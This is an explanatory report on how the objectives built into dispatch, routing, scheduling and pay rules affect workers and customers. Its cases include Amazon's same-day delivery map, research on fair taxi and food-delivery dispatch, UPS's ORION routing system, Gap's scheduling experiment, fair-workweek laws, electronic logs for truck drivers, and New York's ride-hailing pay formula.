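The ambulance results depend on assumptions about the time before anyone calls for help. Erkut and colleagues assumed that 39 percent of cardiac arrests have no witness and that in those cases it takes half an hour on average until someone phones. They call this a rough estimate and found that changing it moved the survival curve by at most a few percentage points. They also take it as given that the real aim of an ambulance service is to save as many patients as possible. A district that pays for its station through local taxes might disagree and vote to keep an ambulance that saves few lives.

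Politics probably matters most for hazardous cargo, because accidents are rare. The United States recorded 15 deaths from hazardous cargo incidents in 2003, while a single petrol truck explosion in a tunnel in Afghanistan in 1982 killed 2,700 people. Few regions have enough accidents to show which formula predicted the harm best. News coverage and rumour can also turn a minor spill into demands for a ban, as Erkut, Tjandra and Verter describe. In the thirty-truck example, an equity constraint sends trucks past a hundred people who had none before. The model includes the smaller gap between the zones but has no variable for whether those people would agree or block the road.

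## Trip and order records from delivery and ride-hailing companies

People outside a delivery or ride-hailing company rarely see the formula it uses, but they can see some of the results, such as which addresses get a service, how long drivers wait between jobs and how many stops a van makes. Since 2016, journalists, universities and drivers have gathered records of these results, and some companies have published their own figures. The records describe real customers and workers, but readers usually have to infer the reasons behind the numbers.

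### Gaps in the same-day map

In April 2016 the news agency Bloomberg mapped where Amazon offered free same-day delivery to members of Prime, its paid subscription. Shoppers could only check on Amazon's website whether a given ZIP code qualified, but the page's source code contained the whole list, as Knight Lab's *How a holiday shopping story led to an investigation of equal access* (2016) explains. Bloomberg's graphics team copied the list and matched it to census data on race. In Atlanta, Chicago, Dallas and Washington, black residents were about half as likely as white residents to live in a covered area, according to MIT Technology Review (2016). The service also left out the Bronx in New York and the three ZIP codes of Roxbury in Boston. About 59 percent of Roxbury's residents are black, and the service covered the areas on every side of it, as Boston magazine's *Amazon Offers Same-Day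 Delivery Everywhere in Boston* reported.

Craig Berman, an Amazon vice president, replied that demographics played no role. The company said it had started with ZIP codes where many Prime members lived, and GeekWire noted that Bloomberg had no evidence of decisions based on race. Berman also said the service was new and would eventually reach every ZIP code in its cities, with no set timetable. A passage of Bloomberg's story reproduced in *Reflections on Amazon same-day delivery excluding Roxbury* (2018) weakens that defence. Between Bloomberg's first inquiry in February and publication, Amazon announced twelve new cities but did not extend the service to the excluded majority-black areas in its existing ones. A week after the story appeared, Amazon confirmed that Roxbury would get the service, according to WBUR's *How To Teach Ethics To Algorithms* (2016). Either serving Roxbury had never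 been very expensive, or bad publicity had made excluding it more expensive than serving it.

A hypothetical city shows how a rule that never mentions race can produce such a map. Suppose 40 percent of richer households and 15 percent of poorer ones subscribe, whatever their race, and the company offers same-day delivery only in ZIP codes where at least a quarter of households subscribe. A ZIP code where 70 percent of households are richer has a subscription rate of 32.5 percent and gets the service. One where only 30 percent are richer has a rate of 22.5 percent and does not. If 80 percent of the city's white residents and 40 percent of its black residents live in the first kind of area, black residents are half as likely to have same-day delivery. The disparity comes from where people live, which in American cities is due in large part to past housing discrimination. No household in the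 second kind of area gets same-day delivery, whatever its race or income, though subscribers there pay the full fee.

The cut-off is a choice, and so is applying it to one ZIP code at a time. Amazon's couriers already drove to the neighbourhoods around Roxbury, so serving Roxbury too would probably have taken little extra driving, but a rule that scores each area separately doesn't account for that. The rule can also perpetuate the gap, because people without same-day delivery have less reason to subscribe. *Amazon, Race, and Same-Day Delivery*, a post on the map blog The Map Room, lists driving distance from the warehouse as another input and notes that the demographics behind such data are not racially neutral. Berman's answer may have been entirely accurate about the inputs to the decision, but Bloomberg's maps showed the resulting coverage.

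### Slower Prime deliveries in Washington

District of Columbia Attorney General Brian Schwalb sued Amazon in December 2024, alleging that in mid-2022 it imposed a delivery "exclusion" on ZIP codes 20019 and 20020. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Cites Safety for Slower Deliveries* (2024) describes the two areas as low-income and predominantly black. According to the complaint, Amazon stopped using its own branded trucks there and gave the parcels to carriers such as UPS and the Postal Service, knowing they would be slower. His office's *Attorney General Schwalb Sues Amazon* gives the number of Prime members affected as about 48,000, who would pay about $6.7 million a year at $139 each. Schwalb also alleges that Amazon misled members who complained into thinking the delays were a coincidence. Axios' *D.C. sues Amazon for excluding majority Black ZIP codes from Prime delivery* (2024) reported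 that he wants the court to reverse the exclusion and award damages.

Amazon cited its drivers' safety. It called the charges of discrimination and deception "categorically false", according to TribLive. Washington Examiner's *Amazon sued for excluding DC wards from Prime benefits* (2024) reported, citing an unnamed company source, that Amazon drivers had suffered carjackings and armed robberies in the area. It also reported that carjackings in the two wards doubled between 2022 and 2023. Amazon began the exclusion in mid-2022, before that increase, so the increase may explain why Amazon kept the exclusion but not why it started it.

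If Amazon's account is right, its planners considered the danger to drivers, which routing models often omit, and customers waited longer for their parcels as a result. UPS drivers and letter carriers still delivered those parcels, so they took on part of the danger. The added risk may be small, since letter carriers visit most addresses anyway.

Schwalb sued Amazon for deception under the District's consumer protection law, as the law firm Kelley Drye's *DC AG Sues Amazon for Failing to Deliver Prime Membership Benefits* explains, so his case does not depend on whether the trade-off was a good one. He accepted that Amazon may change its operations, but objected that it had secretly given members in some ZIP codes slower deliveries for the same fee. On that argument, Amazon might have been able to keep the slower deliveries if it had told its members about them.

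### Sharing work among taxi drivers

Dispatch software also divides work among drivers, and researchers with trip records can replay the same requests under a different objective. Sühr, Biega and colleagues (2019), in *Two-Sided Fairness for Repeated Matchings in Two-Sided Markets*, used a month of data from 2016 on 1,462 drivers and 231,268 jobs at a taxi company in a large Asian city. They suspected that the company always sent the nearest free taxi, and the data supported this, since no other free taxi was ever closer than the one sent. Drivers were plentiful, with only about 20 percent of their capacity in use. The lower-earning half of drivers received 28 percent of the income, and the top fifth received 40 percent.

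Sühr and colleagues measured income in kilometres. A job's value to a driver, u, is the length of the trip minus the distance to the pickup. The pickup distance, d, also stands for the passenger's wait. In each round the software assigns waiting passengers to free drivers so as to minimize

λ · Σ |B − (U + u)| + (1 − λ) · Σ d,

where U is what a driver has earned so far and B is the most that any driver has earned. The first sum covers the drivers and the second the passengers. With λ at 0 only passengers count, and with λ at 1 only drivers do. Another version divides each driver's income by time on duty, in order to equalize hourly pay. Sühr and colleagues also tried a simpler rule that lets the lowest earner choose first. The table compares each rule with sending the nearest driver. Inequality here is a *generalized entropy index*, which is zero when everyone earns the same.

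| Dispatch rule | Drivers' total income | Inequality of monthly income | Inequality of hourly income | Total pickup distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest monthly income chooses first | −41% | −99.6% | −21% | +190% |
| Lowest hourly income chooses first | −42% | −69% | −97% | +194% |
| Formula with monthly income, λ = 1 | +0.3% | −13% | −7% | −1% |
| Formula with hourly income, λ = 1 | −3% | +135% | +444% | +13% |
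| Formula with hourly income, λ = 0.5 | +1% | −3% | −1% | −4% |
| Formula with λ = 0 | +1% | +2% | −1% | −5% |

Letting the lowest-earning driver choose first made incomes nearly equal by lowering almost everyone's. The median driver's income fell 38 percent because taxis crossed the city for passengers whom another driver could have reached in minutes.

The formula with λ at 1 did surprisingly little for equality, and its arithmetic suggests why. Suppose the top earner has 100 km, Ann has 20 and Ben has 80. A job is worth 10 km to Ann and 11 to Ben, who is a little closer. If Ann takes it, the shortfalls are 70 and 20, a total of 90. If Ben takes it, they are 80 and 9, a total of 89, so the software picks Ben. A kilometre reduces the total shortfall by the same amount whoever earns it, so until somebody overtakes the top earner, the formula maximizes total income. Squaring the shortfalls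 would give Ann the job, because the total would be 5,300 if she took it and 6,481 if Ben did.

The hourly version had a worse flaw because dividing by time on duty makes the same job raise a newcomer's average far more than a veteran's. The software therefore kept sending work to newcomers, even distant ones. Drivers with more than nine days of active time got almost nothing per hour, and hourly inequality rose more than fivefold under an objective meant to reduce it. Sühr and colleagues also blame the benchmark, since a driver who earns a high rate and then goes home sets a target that nobody can reach. They suggest comparing drivers only with those currently free to take a job.

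With λ set to 0.5, the hourly formula gave both passengers and drivers slightly better results than the company's rule. Sühr and colleagues warn that such gains may be due to chance in where the drivers ended up.

### Raising the lowest earner in Manhattan

Lesmana, Zhang and Bei (2019), in *Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in On-Demand Ridesourcing*, used a max-min objective on New York taxi records. Each driver v has earned h(v) so far and would earn w(v) from the next assignment, which is the length of the trip in seconds minus the time spent driving to it. They define

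efficiency = Σ (h(v) + w(v)), fairness = min (h(v) + w(v)).

The method of Lesmana and colleagues starts from the most efficient assignment. Any driver whose total falls below a chosen threshold instead gets their job from the fairest assignment. If this displaces another driver, that driver also moves to their job from the fairest assignment, and so on until nobody is displaced. They prove that a platform can reach a share λ of the best possible fairness while keeping at least 2/(2 + λ) of the best possible efficiency, less an allowance for differences in pickup time. No method can guarantee more, so full fairness can reduce efficiency by a third in the worst case.

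The efficiency loss was much smaller on the trip records. The tests used taxi trips within Manhattan between 5 and 7 p.m. in May 2013, some 32,000 to 57,000 requests a day. In the least favourable test of a single batch of requests, the lowest driver total rose from 51 seconds to 328, and efficiency fell by less than 6 percent. Over the full two hours, with 2,000 vehicles, the efficiency loss was negligible.

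Several choices in the set-up helped this result. The efficiency total includes earlier earnings, which no assignment can change, so in the single batch the loss was more than 6 percent of the new earnings. Lesmana and colleagues made up those earlier earnings and placed the vehicles where each could reach plenty of requests. They also assumed that a taxi stays where it drops its last passenger, so they deleted requests ending far from other pickups, up to 4 percent of the total. Drivers have most reason to avoid passengers bound for remote places, and a fair rule must decide who takes them. The objective has no separate term for a passenger's wait. The wait has a limit, 150 seconds in the two-hour test, and below that it counts only through the time the driver spends getting to the pickup.

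### Equal pay and longer rides in food delivery

In *FairFoody*, Gupta, Yadav and colleagues (2022) used six days of orders from a food delivery company in three Indian cities. They first replayed the orders with FoodMatch, a published method that aims only at fast delivery. Pay was very unequal, with a Gini coefficient above 0.5 in every city. Hours worked did not explain the inequality, which mainly reflected where in the city each rider worked. These earnings are simulated, so the company's actual pay may have been either more or less unequal.

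Gupta and colleagues then changed the objective. A rider's income is

income = (driving time + 0.8 · waiting time at restaurants) / time logged in,

and the software minimizes the highest income minus the lowest. One constraint protects customers: the rider may be at most a set multiple of the nearest rider's distance away. The Gini coefficient fell to between 0.035 and 0.047. Deliveries took only 0.1 to 0.2 minutes longer on average, and about three-quarters of riders earned more.

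Customers hardly noticed because restaurants need time to cook. If the food takes nine minutes, a rider eight minutes away delivers it as soon as a rider two minutes away. But the distant rider has travelled four times as far to the restaurant, and the income formula counts the extra distance as extra pay. The objective is the range of riders' incomes, one of the measures that can improve when everyone works longer.

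Some months later, the same research group measured that cost in *Gigs with Guarantees* (Nair, Yadav and colleagues, 2022) and proposed a replacement, Work4Food. Under Work4Food, the platform guarantees each rider a certain amount of paid time for every hour logged in and pays cash for any shortfall. These are the results for the city they call B.

| | FoodMatch | FairFoody | Work4Food |
|---|---|---|---|
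| Average delivery time (minutes) | 15.91 | 16.08 | 16.68 |
| Gini coefficient of income per logged-in hour | 0.63 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Average work per rider (hours) | 2.31 | 3.26 | 2.19 |
| Platform's payments (millions of hours' pay) | 1.75 | 2.46 | 1.85 |

FairFoody made riders work 41 percent longer to deliver the same orders. In the simulation, the platform pays for the extra time and riders buy the fuel. In practice, as both papers note, platforms usually pay a small fee per order, so the longer rides would earn riders no extra money.

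Work4Food is nearly as equal. It costs the platform about 6 percent more than FoodMatch, and its deliveries are 46 seconds slower. Nair and colleagues prove that under ideal conditions the cheapest guarantee equals the ratio of total work to total logged-in time. A higher guarantee costs no more, but some riders then get their money through work and others as cash. The platform can also turn away a rider when it predicts too little work to meet the guarantee. Riders it turns away earn nothing, and a Gini coefficient calculated only for accepted riders leaves them out.

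*Towards Fairness in Online Service with k Servers* (2023) models food delivery with a max-min objective instead. Lowering the highest income does not improve this objective, but long rides still can if riding time counts as income.

### Unpaid waiting in Uber drivers' records

British law lets people demand a copy of the data a company holds on them. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.5 million trips from 258 Uber drivers who had requested their data through Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers. In early 2023 Uber began to replace a fixed commission with "dynamic pricing", which sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for every trip.

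How much drivers earn per hour depends on which hours count. Uber counts the time from accepting a job to dropping off the passenger. An employment tribunal, and later the Supreme Court, also counted time spent logged in and waiting. In the year after the change, average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, fell from £37.01 to £35.91 by Uber's definition and from £22.20 to £19.06 by the tribunal's. The second drop is larger because drivers spent longer waiting. In most months since 2023, they have waited longer than they have driven passengers. More waiting drivers mean quicker pickups for passengers at almost no cost to the company. As one driver said, "They have no cost, but we have cost". An objective that counted waiting time as labour would include the cost of each additional idle car.

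Uber has said that its share of fares is stable. The mean share did stay at 25 percent, but the median rose to 29 percent, and Uber took a larger share of expensive trips and lost money on some others. Of 114 drivers with records for the full year before and after, 93 earned less per hour and 21 earned more. Past trips also became a poor guide to pay in 2023. A statistical model trained on 2021 trips predicted 2022 pay well, but the same kind of model trained on 2022 trips predicted 2023 pay far less accurately than guessing the average would have. Models trained on 2023 trips predicted 2024 pay well, so drivers may in time learn the new pattern.

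Binns and colleagues do not claim that dynamic pricing caused the fall in pay or the longer waits. Demand, traffic and the number of drivers also changed, and drivers in their workshops complained about an influx of new drivers. The sample is small compared with Uber's roughly 100,000 British drivers, and people who sign up with a campaigning organization may have had more trouble than most. But the 114 were all still driving a year later, so if those who lost most had already quit, the true losses were larger.

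### UPS and the miles it counted

The parcel company UPS uses a program called ORION to set the order of the day's stops for about 55,000 American drivers, typically 140 to 160 stops per van. *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes* (Holland, Levis and colleagues, 2017), written by UPS employees, reports that the first version looked for the cheapest order that met every promised delivery time. Staff who tested the routes by car concluded that drivers could not use them. The order of stops changed from day to day, parcels were no longer on the shelves in the order of delivery, and shops received goods at the end of the day, when the driver was supposed to collect from them. UPS gave the team twelve months to prove the idea or drop it.

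The second version added what drivers and customers had taken for granted. UPS already had a "base route" for each area, and the team used delivery history to limit how far a customer's place in the order could move. These limits are soft, so the program can break them but incurs a penalty when it does. Jack Levis, who managed the project, told Rosenbush and Stevens (2015), in *At UPS, the Algorithm Is the Driver*, that ORION sometimes had to "give up a penny to make the results more stable". The team also penalized left turns on busy streets and zigzagging across them, because both make accidents more likely.

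Some of the prices are public. Levis said in Transport Topics' *UPS Routing Program ORION Helps Drivers Trim Miles, Reduce Costs* that cutting one mile per driver per day is worth $50 million a year to UPS and cutting one minute is worth $14.6 million, so a mile counts for about as much as three and a half minutes. In an example from Rosenbush and Stevens, a customer's request for delivery between 11 a.m. and 1 p.m. adds 1.39 miles and costs UPS $1.99. No such price is available for a left turn. Much of ORION is patented, but UPS keeps the details of the algorithm as a trade secret.

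The missing penalty value matters to the drivers. One driver, who asked not to be named, told Rosenbush and Stevens that ORION's routes called for more left turns and for reversing, though UPS trains drivers to avoid both. A spokeswoman answered that the program does not direct drivers to violate safety rules. Both may be right, because a penalty discourages left turns without forbidding them, and the program will still choose one whenever the alternative scores worse overall.

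UPS spent more than $295 million on its routing system, ORION, and expected it to save $300 to $400 million a year. By late 2014, ORION had shortened the routes using it by an average of seven to eight miles. At $50 million a year per mile, this comes to $350 to $400 million, close to the company's estimate. INFORMS, the professional society that gave the project its Edelman award, also reports annual savings of 10 million gallons of fuel and 100,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. These are the company's own estimates, though driving fewer miles does benefit people along the road.

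None of these figures measure drivers' effort. In UPS's presentation for the award, a driver said that he used to make 110 stops a day and now made 115 to 118 in the same time (INFORMS 2016). He meant it as praise, and he liked being able to concentrate on safety and customers. But each extra stop means climbing out and carrying something to a door, so his workload measured in stops rose by 5 to 7 percent, even if his mileage fell. Holland and colleagues note that better estimates of each route's length let planners assign parcels to vans more efficiently, which brought further savings. Such changes can affect drivers differently. The anonymous driver said that a rural colleague saved more than 20 miles a day, but that his own urban routes grew longer when UPS merged routes to reduce their number.

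Other drivers found the routes baffling or wrong. Teamsters for Democratic Union's *Meet ORION*, from a reform group in the drivers' union, describes instructions to drive the wrong way down a one-way street and to serve both sides of a divided road. Bad map data probably explains much of this, since UPS spent about six days per route on map corrections and training. Tim Ahn, a driver for 20 years, told Rosenbush and Stevens that ORION had him do things in the morning that saved miles later. Drivers could still choose their own order but had to explain why. These accounts are not based on a systematic survey of drivers, so they give examples of what can go wrong but not how often it does.

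### Working back to the objective

Records can sometimes identify a rule almost completely. The Asian taxi company's trips matched nearest-driver dispatch every time, and a company that weighed drivers' incomes would surely have sent a more distant taxi at least once in a month. Amazon's 2016 map is harder to interpret, because selecting areas by subscription rate, distance from a warehouse or race would have produced much the same boundaries. Separating these explanations requires ZIP codes where they predict different service, such as a mostly black area with many subscribers. If Amazon had skipped areas like that and served mostly white ones with few subscribers, its explanation would have failed. But Brueck (2016) noted in Fortune that Amazon does not publish hard figures on Prime membership, so nobody outside the company could run this test.

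Sühr and colleagues point out that when a simulation replays old requests under a new objective, it makes drivers and passengers accept assignments they might refuse in reality. A driver whom the fair rule sends across the city may switch to another platform, and one who had almost quit may stay.

Even a complete set of records doesn't show what a company intended. Delivery times in the two Washington ZIP codes could show that parcels arrived late, but a shortage of vans would cause the same delays. The word "exclusion", which Schwalb says was Amazon's internal name for the change, is better evidence that the change was deliberate.

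## Field and natural experiments on shift schedules, driver monitoring and pay rules

Researchers could not tell from Uber's trip records whether dynamic pricing lowered its drivers' pay. To isolate a rule's effect, they need to compare people subject to it with similar people who are not. A randomized experiment assigns people to these groups by chance, while in a natural experiment a law or a deadline divides them. Researchers studying natural experiments often use *difference-in-differences*. They measure how much an outcome changed for the people under the new rule and subtract how much it changed for the others over the same period. This removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, such as a recession, but not of something that happened only where the rule applied.

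### Staffing to the forecast

Most large shops and restaurants schedule staff by forecast. *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales* (Williams, Lambert and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual procedure. The finance department takes a store's sales or customer traffic from the same week of the previous year and adjusts it for trends and weather. A formula converts the expected sales into hours of labour. The software assigns those hours to full-time staff first, then spreads the rest over many part-timers according to their stated availability.

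Suppose a shop needs 60 hours of work on a quiet Saturday and 100 on a busy one, pays $15 an hour, and does not know until the morning which kind of Saturday it will be. If it schedules 100 hours, it pays $600 for hours it doesn't need on every quiet Saturday. If it makes 40 of those hours "on-call" shifts, which it can cancel that morning without pay, it avoids that expense. The people on call have still kept the day free, and may have paid for childcare or turned down other work. If the objective counts only wages, the change appears as a $600 saving, although part of the burden has moved to the staff.

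### Stable schedules at Gap

Williams and colleagues tested an alternative in 28 Gap clothing stores around San Francisco and Chicago between November 2015 and August 2016. They randomly assigned 25 of the stores and kept three that had already tried the scheme in the treatment group, which gave 19 treatment stores and 9 control stores. Gap had just abolished on-call shifts and introduced two weeks' notice of schedules in all its American stores, so the experiment measured the effect of steps beyond these.

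The scheme had five parts. Managers tried to standardize shift start and end times, give each employee the same shifts from week to week, and offer a core group a soft guarantee of at least 20 hours a week. Employees could swap shifts through an app. Thirteen stores also got extra staff at set times, at no cost to their own budgets. Gap did not change its scheduling software, and managers who followed the scheme usually had to override it.

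Schedules became only a little steadier. In weeks with the scheme, 41 percent of shifts began or ended at least 15 minutes away from the published time, against 46 percent in other weeks. The 2018 report put the rise in median sales at 7 percent and the rise in sales per hour of labour at 5 percent. The peer-reviewed paper on the experiment, *Doing Well by Doing Good*, reports a smaller rise in sales, 3.3 percent, along with 1.8 percent less labour and 5.1 percent higher productivity. Its estimate is safer because it classes every store by its random assignment, whether or not the manager carried out the scheme. The 2018 report valued the extra sales at $2.9 million, but the later figure would probably put them at less than half that.

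About a third of the productivity gain came from fewer hours of work. Productivity here means sales divided by hours, so it rises when employees work less, even if they wanted to work more, as about half of the part-timers did. The average associate did not get more hours, with 16.6 scheduled a week during the scheme and 17.7 otherwise. Some of the reduction was voluntary, since employees who used the app to give away shifts worked about an hour less in those weeks. Hours for the 77 people in the core group rose from 21 to 26 a week, and their colleagues do not seem to have lost hours as a result.

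Williams, Lambert and colleagues (2019), in *Stable Scheduling Study Health Outcomes Report*, found that employees rated their sleep 6 to 8 percent better, but the evidence on stress, physical symptoms and money worries was mixed. Only about half of the employees answered the surveys.

The experiment is also limited to one chain, which helped pay for it, and to managers who had agreed to take part. The five steps were introduced together, so it is unclear which of them raised sales. The extra staff in 13 stores might alone account for the increase, although they cost only about $31,200 in total.

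Changes in customer traffic explained only 30 percent of the variation in weekly payroll hours at Gap stores. Store managers attributed much of the remaining instability to headquarters, which changed deliveries and promotions at short notice and sent executives on visits. One manager, given four days' warning of a visit, added 100 to 150 hours of work. A forecast that sets staffing too low can also lead to another low forecast, because an understaffed store sells less and next year's hours depend on this year's sales.

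The results suggest that Gap's scheduling formula was faulty even by the company's own standard, because it omitted costs that the company bore, such as the loss of experienced staff. Correcting such an error does not require shareholders to give up profit. The experiment is much less informative about shops where steady schedules would cost money, and there someone has to decide how much employees' free time is worth.

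### Seattle's price on short notice

Since July 2017, a Seattle law has required retail and food companies with at least 500 employees worldwide to give hourly workers in the city two weeks' notice of their schedules. An employer who later moves a shift owes an extra hour's pay, and one who cancels a shift owes half the pay for the lost hours. Workers may refuse a shift that starts less than ten hours after their last one, or work it for time and a half.

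These rules add penalties to the employer's objective. Before the law, for example, cancelling a six-hour shift at $15 an hour saved $90, so a manager would cancel whenever the worker seemed likely to bring in less than that. The employer may still cancel, but now has to pay a $45 penalty. Cancelling therefore saves only $45, and the shift goes ahead if the worker seems likely to bring in more than that.

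Harknett, Schneider and Irwin (2021), in *Improving health and economic security by reducing work schedule uncertainty*, surveyed workers before Seattle's scheduling law and in the two following years. They recruited participants through Facebook and Instagram advertisements aimed at employees of particular companies. The Seattle group had 754 people at the start and 441 in the second year. The comparison group had 5,394 people at the start, who worked for the same companies in 24 other metropolitan areas.

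Before the law, 57 percent of the Seattle workers had less than two weeks' notice. That share fell by 11 percentage points and did not change in the other cities. Last-minute changes without extra pay fell by 19 points in Seattle and by 6 in the other cities, an estimated effect of 13 points. On-call work, cancellations without pay and closing shifts followed by opening shifts also became rarer, but by amounts that could be due to chance. Relative to the other cities, the share of workers who slept well rose by 11 points, and the share with a hardship such as hunger or unpaid bills fell by 10. Psychological distress did not change.

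Harknett and colleagues also estimated that if all six kinds of unpredictability in their survey disappeared, the share of workers who slept well would rise from 31 to 80 percent. This is a long extrapolation, because the law removed an average of only half of one kind per worker, while the calculation removes three. It also assumes that the law affected sleep only through those six practices.

The main results deserve more trust but also have weaknesses. The respondents were volunteers, and weighting them to resemble the wider workforce could only partly correct for this. There were no surveys from earlier years to show that Seattle and the other cities had been following similar trends. Effects were smaller when the comparison group worked just outside the city limits, which may mean that employers changed their schedules there too, or that conditions were improving across the region for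 other reasons.

### Later evaluations of scheduling laws

Ten American cities, counties and states now have such laws. Schneider, Harknett and Arbelaez (2026) studied five of them in *Fair Workweek Laws in the U.S.*, using survey answers from 87,123 workers, and found results similar to Seattle's. Two weeks' notice became 13 percentage points more common, changes to shift times became 7 points less common, and closing shifts followed by opening shifts became 8 points less common. Cancellations and on-call work showed no clear change. The effects varied widely by place, which Schneider and colleagues take as a sign that local enforcement matters.

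*How Well is Fair Workweek Working?* (Schneider and Harknett, 2026) reviews nine evaluations, three of which Schneider and Harknett helped to write. In one of the other six, Kwon and Raman used the shift records of three large retail chains to compare stores inside Chicago, Philadelphia and Los Angeles with stores just outside. Notice grew by 35 percent in Chicago and by 6 percent in the other two cities, but employees' days and starting times were as irregular as before. Nearly all the laws require notice but not regular schedules, so an employer can comply by announcing an erratic schedule two weeks ahead. Notice helps an employee who has to arrange childcare, but may do nothing for one who wants to take an evening class every Tuesday.

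Employers also do not always pay the penalties they owe for schedule changes. In Chicago, Seattle and New York, more than half of the workers who were owed extra pay for a change said they had received it the last time, but many others had not, according to Equitable Growth's *Payment for schedule changes under Fair Workweek laws in three U.S. cities*. If an employer pays a $15 penalty only six times in ten, a change costs $9 on average, and a manager who knows this will make more changes than lawmakers intended.

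### Electronic logs for truck drivers

American truck drivers may drive at most 11 hours within a 14-hour window. For decades many recorded their hours on paper, which is easy to falsify, so the limit worked like a soft constraint whose penalty was the risk of getting caught. Since December 18, 2017, federal law has required electronic logging devices that record driving time automatically. The limit stayed the same but became much harder to break. The government expected the devices to prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year.

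Drivers are usually paid by the mile, which FreightWaves describes as a reason to drive as much as possible. At 60 miles an hour, a driver covers 660 miles in the legal 11 hours. Suppose she used to cover 700 by driving 40 minutes over the limit and logging only 11 hours. With the device, she can reach 700 only by averaging nearly 64 miles an hour. If she is an independent trucker earning $2.34 a mile, the average rate that FreightWaves gives, the last 40 miles are worth about $94. One more legal hour would earn her about $140 before fuel, which is the shadow price of the hours limit. Under paper logs she could get some of that money by driving longer, but with the device her main way to get it is to drive faster.

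Delays add to the pressure. If a warehouse keeps a driver waiting for five hours, nine hours of the 14-hour window remain, and a 600-mile trip requires an average of 67 miles an hour. The warehouse caused the delay, but under the rule the driver bears the consequences.

Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, used data from about four million roadside inspections to study the US mandate that truckers log their driving hours electronically. Many of the largest companies had installed the devices before the deadline, so they served as a comparison for small companies and independent drivers, who had to change their habits. The worst violations of driving-hour limits fell by about 36 percent soon after the mandate and by more than 50 percent once inspectors enforced it strictly, according to the researchers in EHS Today's *Has Technology Made Highways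 Any Safer?* (2019). But speeding and other unsafe driving increased. Scott and colleagues apply the criminological idea of *offence displacement*, that people who can no longer commit one offence may turn to another. The expected fall in crashes did not appear, and the rule may even have contributed to an increase, according to the University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*.

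The evidence is strongest on compliance, though inspectors choose which trucks to stop and may have looked for different offences once the logs were electronic. It is weakest on crashes, which are rare and also depend on traffic and weather. The devices may have prevented some crashes by reducing fatigue while the speeding caused others, and crash totals cannot separate the two effects.

In *Compliance does not, and never will, equal safety*, Heller and Sanner replied for an association of trucking companies, objecting to the press treating fewer crashes as the main goal of the mandate. Compliance with the hours rules was a goal, but the government had justified the devices with a forecast of the crashes and deaths they would prevent, so it is fair to judge them by that forecast too.

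One obvious fix is to add another constraint, a device that caps the truck's speed. Balthrop warned in Heavy Duty Trucking that this could have side effects, such as impatient motorists stuck behind two trucks doing 62 mph on a two-lane interstate. Paying drivers by the hour would remove the reward for speed, but it would also give them a reason to work slowly, and someone would have to decide which hours to pay for.

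### New York's formula for waiting time

New York City met that question with ride-hailing drivers. According to NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission (2025), a study before the city acted had found that 85 percent of drivers for the large apps earned less than the equivalent of the minimum wage. Since 2019 Uber and Lyft have had to pay at least a set amount for every trip:

pay = (rate per mile · miles + rate per minute · minutes) / utilization rate.

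The *utilization rate* is the share of drivers' logged-in time that they spend with passengers. The city first set it at 58 percent for the whole industry. With the original rates of $0.631 a mile and $0.287 a minute, a trip of 7.5 miles and 30 minutes earns

(0.631 · 7.5 + 0.287 · 30) / 0.58 = 13.34 / 0.58 = $23.00,

which is the example in the proposal by NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission (2023). Dividing by 0.58 is how the formula pays for waiting. A driver who is busy 58 percent of the time spends almost 52 minutes at work for every 30 with a passenger.

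Let P be the hours all drivers spend with passengers, T the hours they spend logged in, and r the pay per passenger hour before the division, which is $26.69 in the example. If the utilization rate is up to date, it equals P/T, and the companies' total bill is

r · P / (P/T) = r · T.

The passenger hours cancel out, so the companies in effect pay $26.69 for every hour a driver is logged in, with or without a passenger. They therefore pay for idle cars, which cost Uber almost nothing in Britain.

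That price gives a company a reason to have fewer idle cars. It could hire fewer drivers or stop drivers from logging in when business is slow. If a driver is logged in for ten hours, 5.8 of them with passengers, and the app locks every driver out for one of the waiting hours, the share of logged-in time spent with passengers rises from 58% to about 64%. The city resets the rate each year from the previous year's figures.

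| | No lockouts | One hour locked out |
|---|---|---|
| Hours in the car | 10 | 10 |
| Hours logged in | 10 | 9 |
| Hours with passengers | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Utilization rate as measured | 58% | 64.4% |
| Pay for the sample trip the next year | $23.00 | $20.70 |
| Pay for the same day's work the next year | $266.85 | $240.17 |

The driver carries the same passengers and is away from home just as long, but her pay falls by 10 percent because the time she spends parked with the app closed no longer counts as waiting. Under a single industry-wide rate, a company that locks drivers out shares the saving with its competitor, so the incentive to lock drivers out would have been stronger under the city's original plan to give each company its own rate.

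### The 2024 lockouts and the new rule

Uber and Lyft locked drivers out during 2024. David Do, who chaired the commission, told the city council that the main purpose was to artificially inflate the utilization rate, according to the transcript in citymeetings.nyc's *Driver lockouts and proposed rule changes* (2025). Transport Topics' *NYC Sets Smaller Driver Pay Raise After Uber, Lyft Resistance* reported that Uber spokesman Josh Gold blamed the direct link between pay and utilization for creating perverse incentives. Both sides thus agreed that the formula rewarded lockouts, but disagreed about whether to fault the formula or the companies that exploited it.

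In June 2025 the commission raised minimum pay by 5 percent and stopped updating the utilization rate automatically, so that it can consider lockouts before adjusting the rate. Companies must announce a lockout 72 hours ahead. They may not lock out a driver for at least 16 hours after the driver begins accepting trips, and each violation carries a $500 fine, according to WageIndicator's *What NYC’s 5% Ride-Hailing Pay Increase Really Means*. Like Seattle's law for shop staff, the notice period at least gives drivers time to make other plans.

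The sample trip now pays at least $29.07, about 26 percent more than in 2019. Uber, which has an interest in the matter, said that it expected no more lockouts. Equally important, the company had already stopped taking on new drivers and kept a waiting list. Drivers with accounts have gained protection, but people on the list cannot drive for Uber at all and are not counted in any utilization rate.

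### Couriers paid by the hour

Since December 2023, New York has required delivery apps to pay food couriers a minimum that began at $17.96 an hour and reached $21.44 in April 2025, not counting tips. An app can pay this rate for all the time couriers are connected, including waiting, or pay a higher rate, initially about 50 cents a minute, only for time on deliveries. The two methods pay the same when a courier is busy 60 percent of the time. Ten connected hours at $17.96 come to about $180, as do six hours of deliveries at 50 cents a minute.

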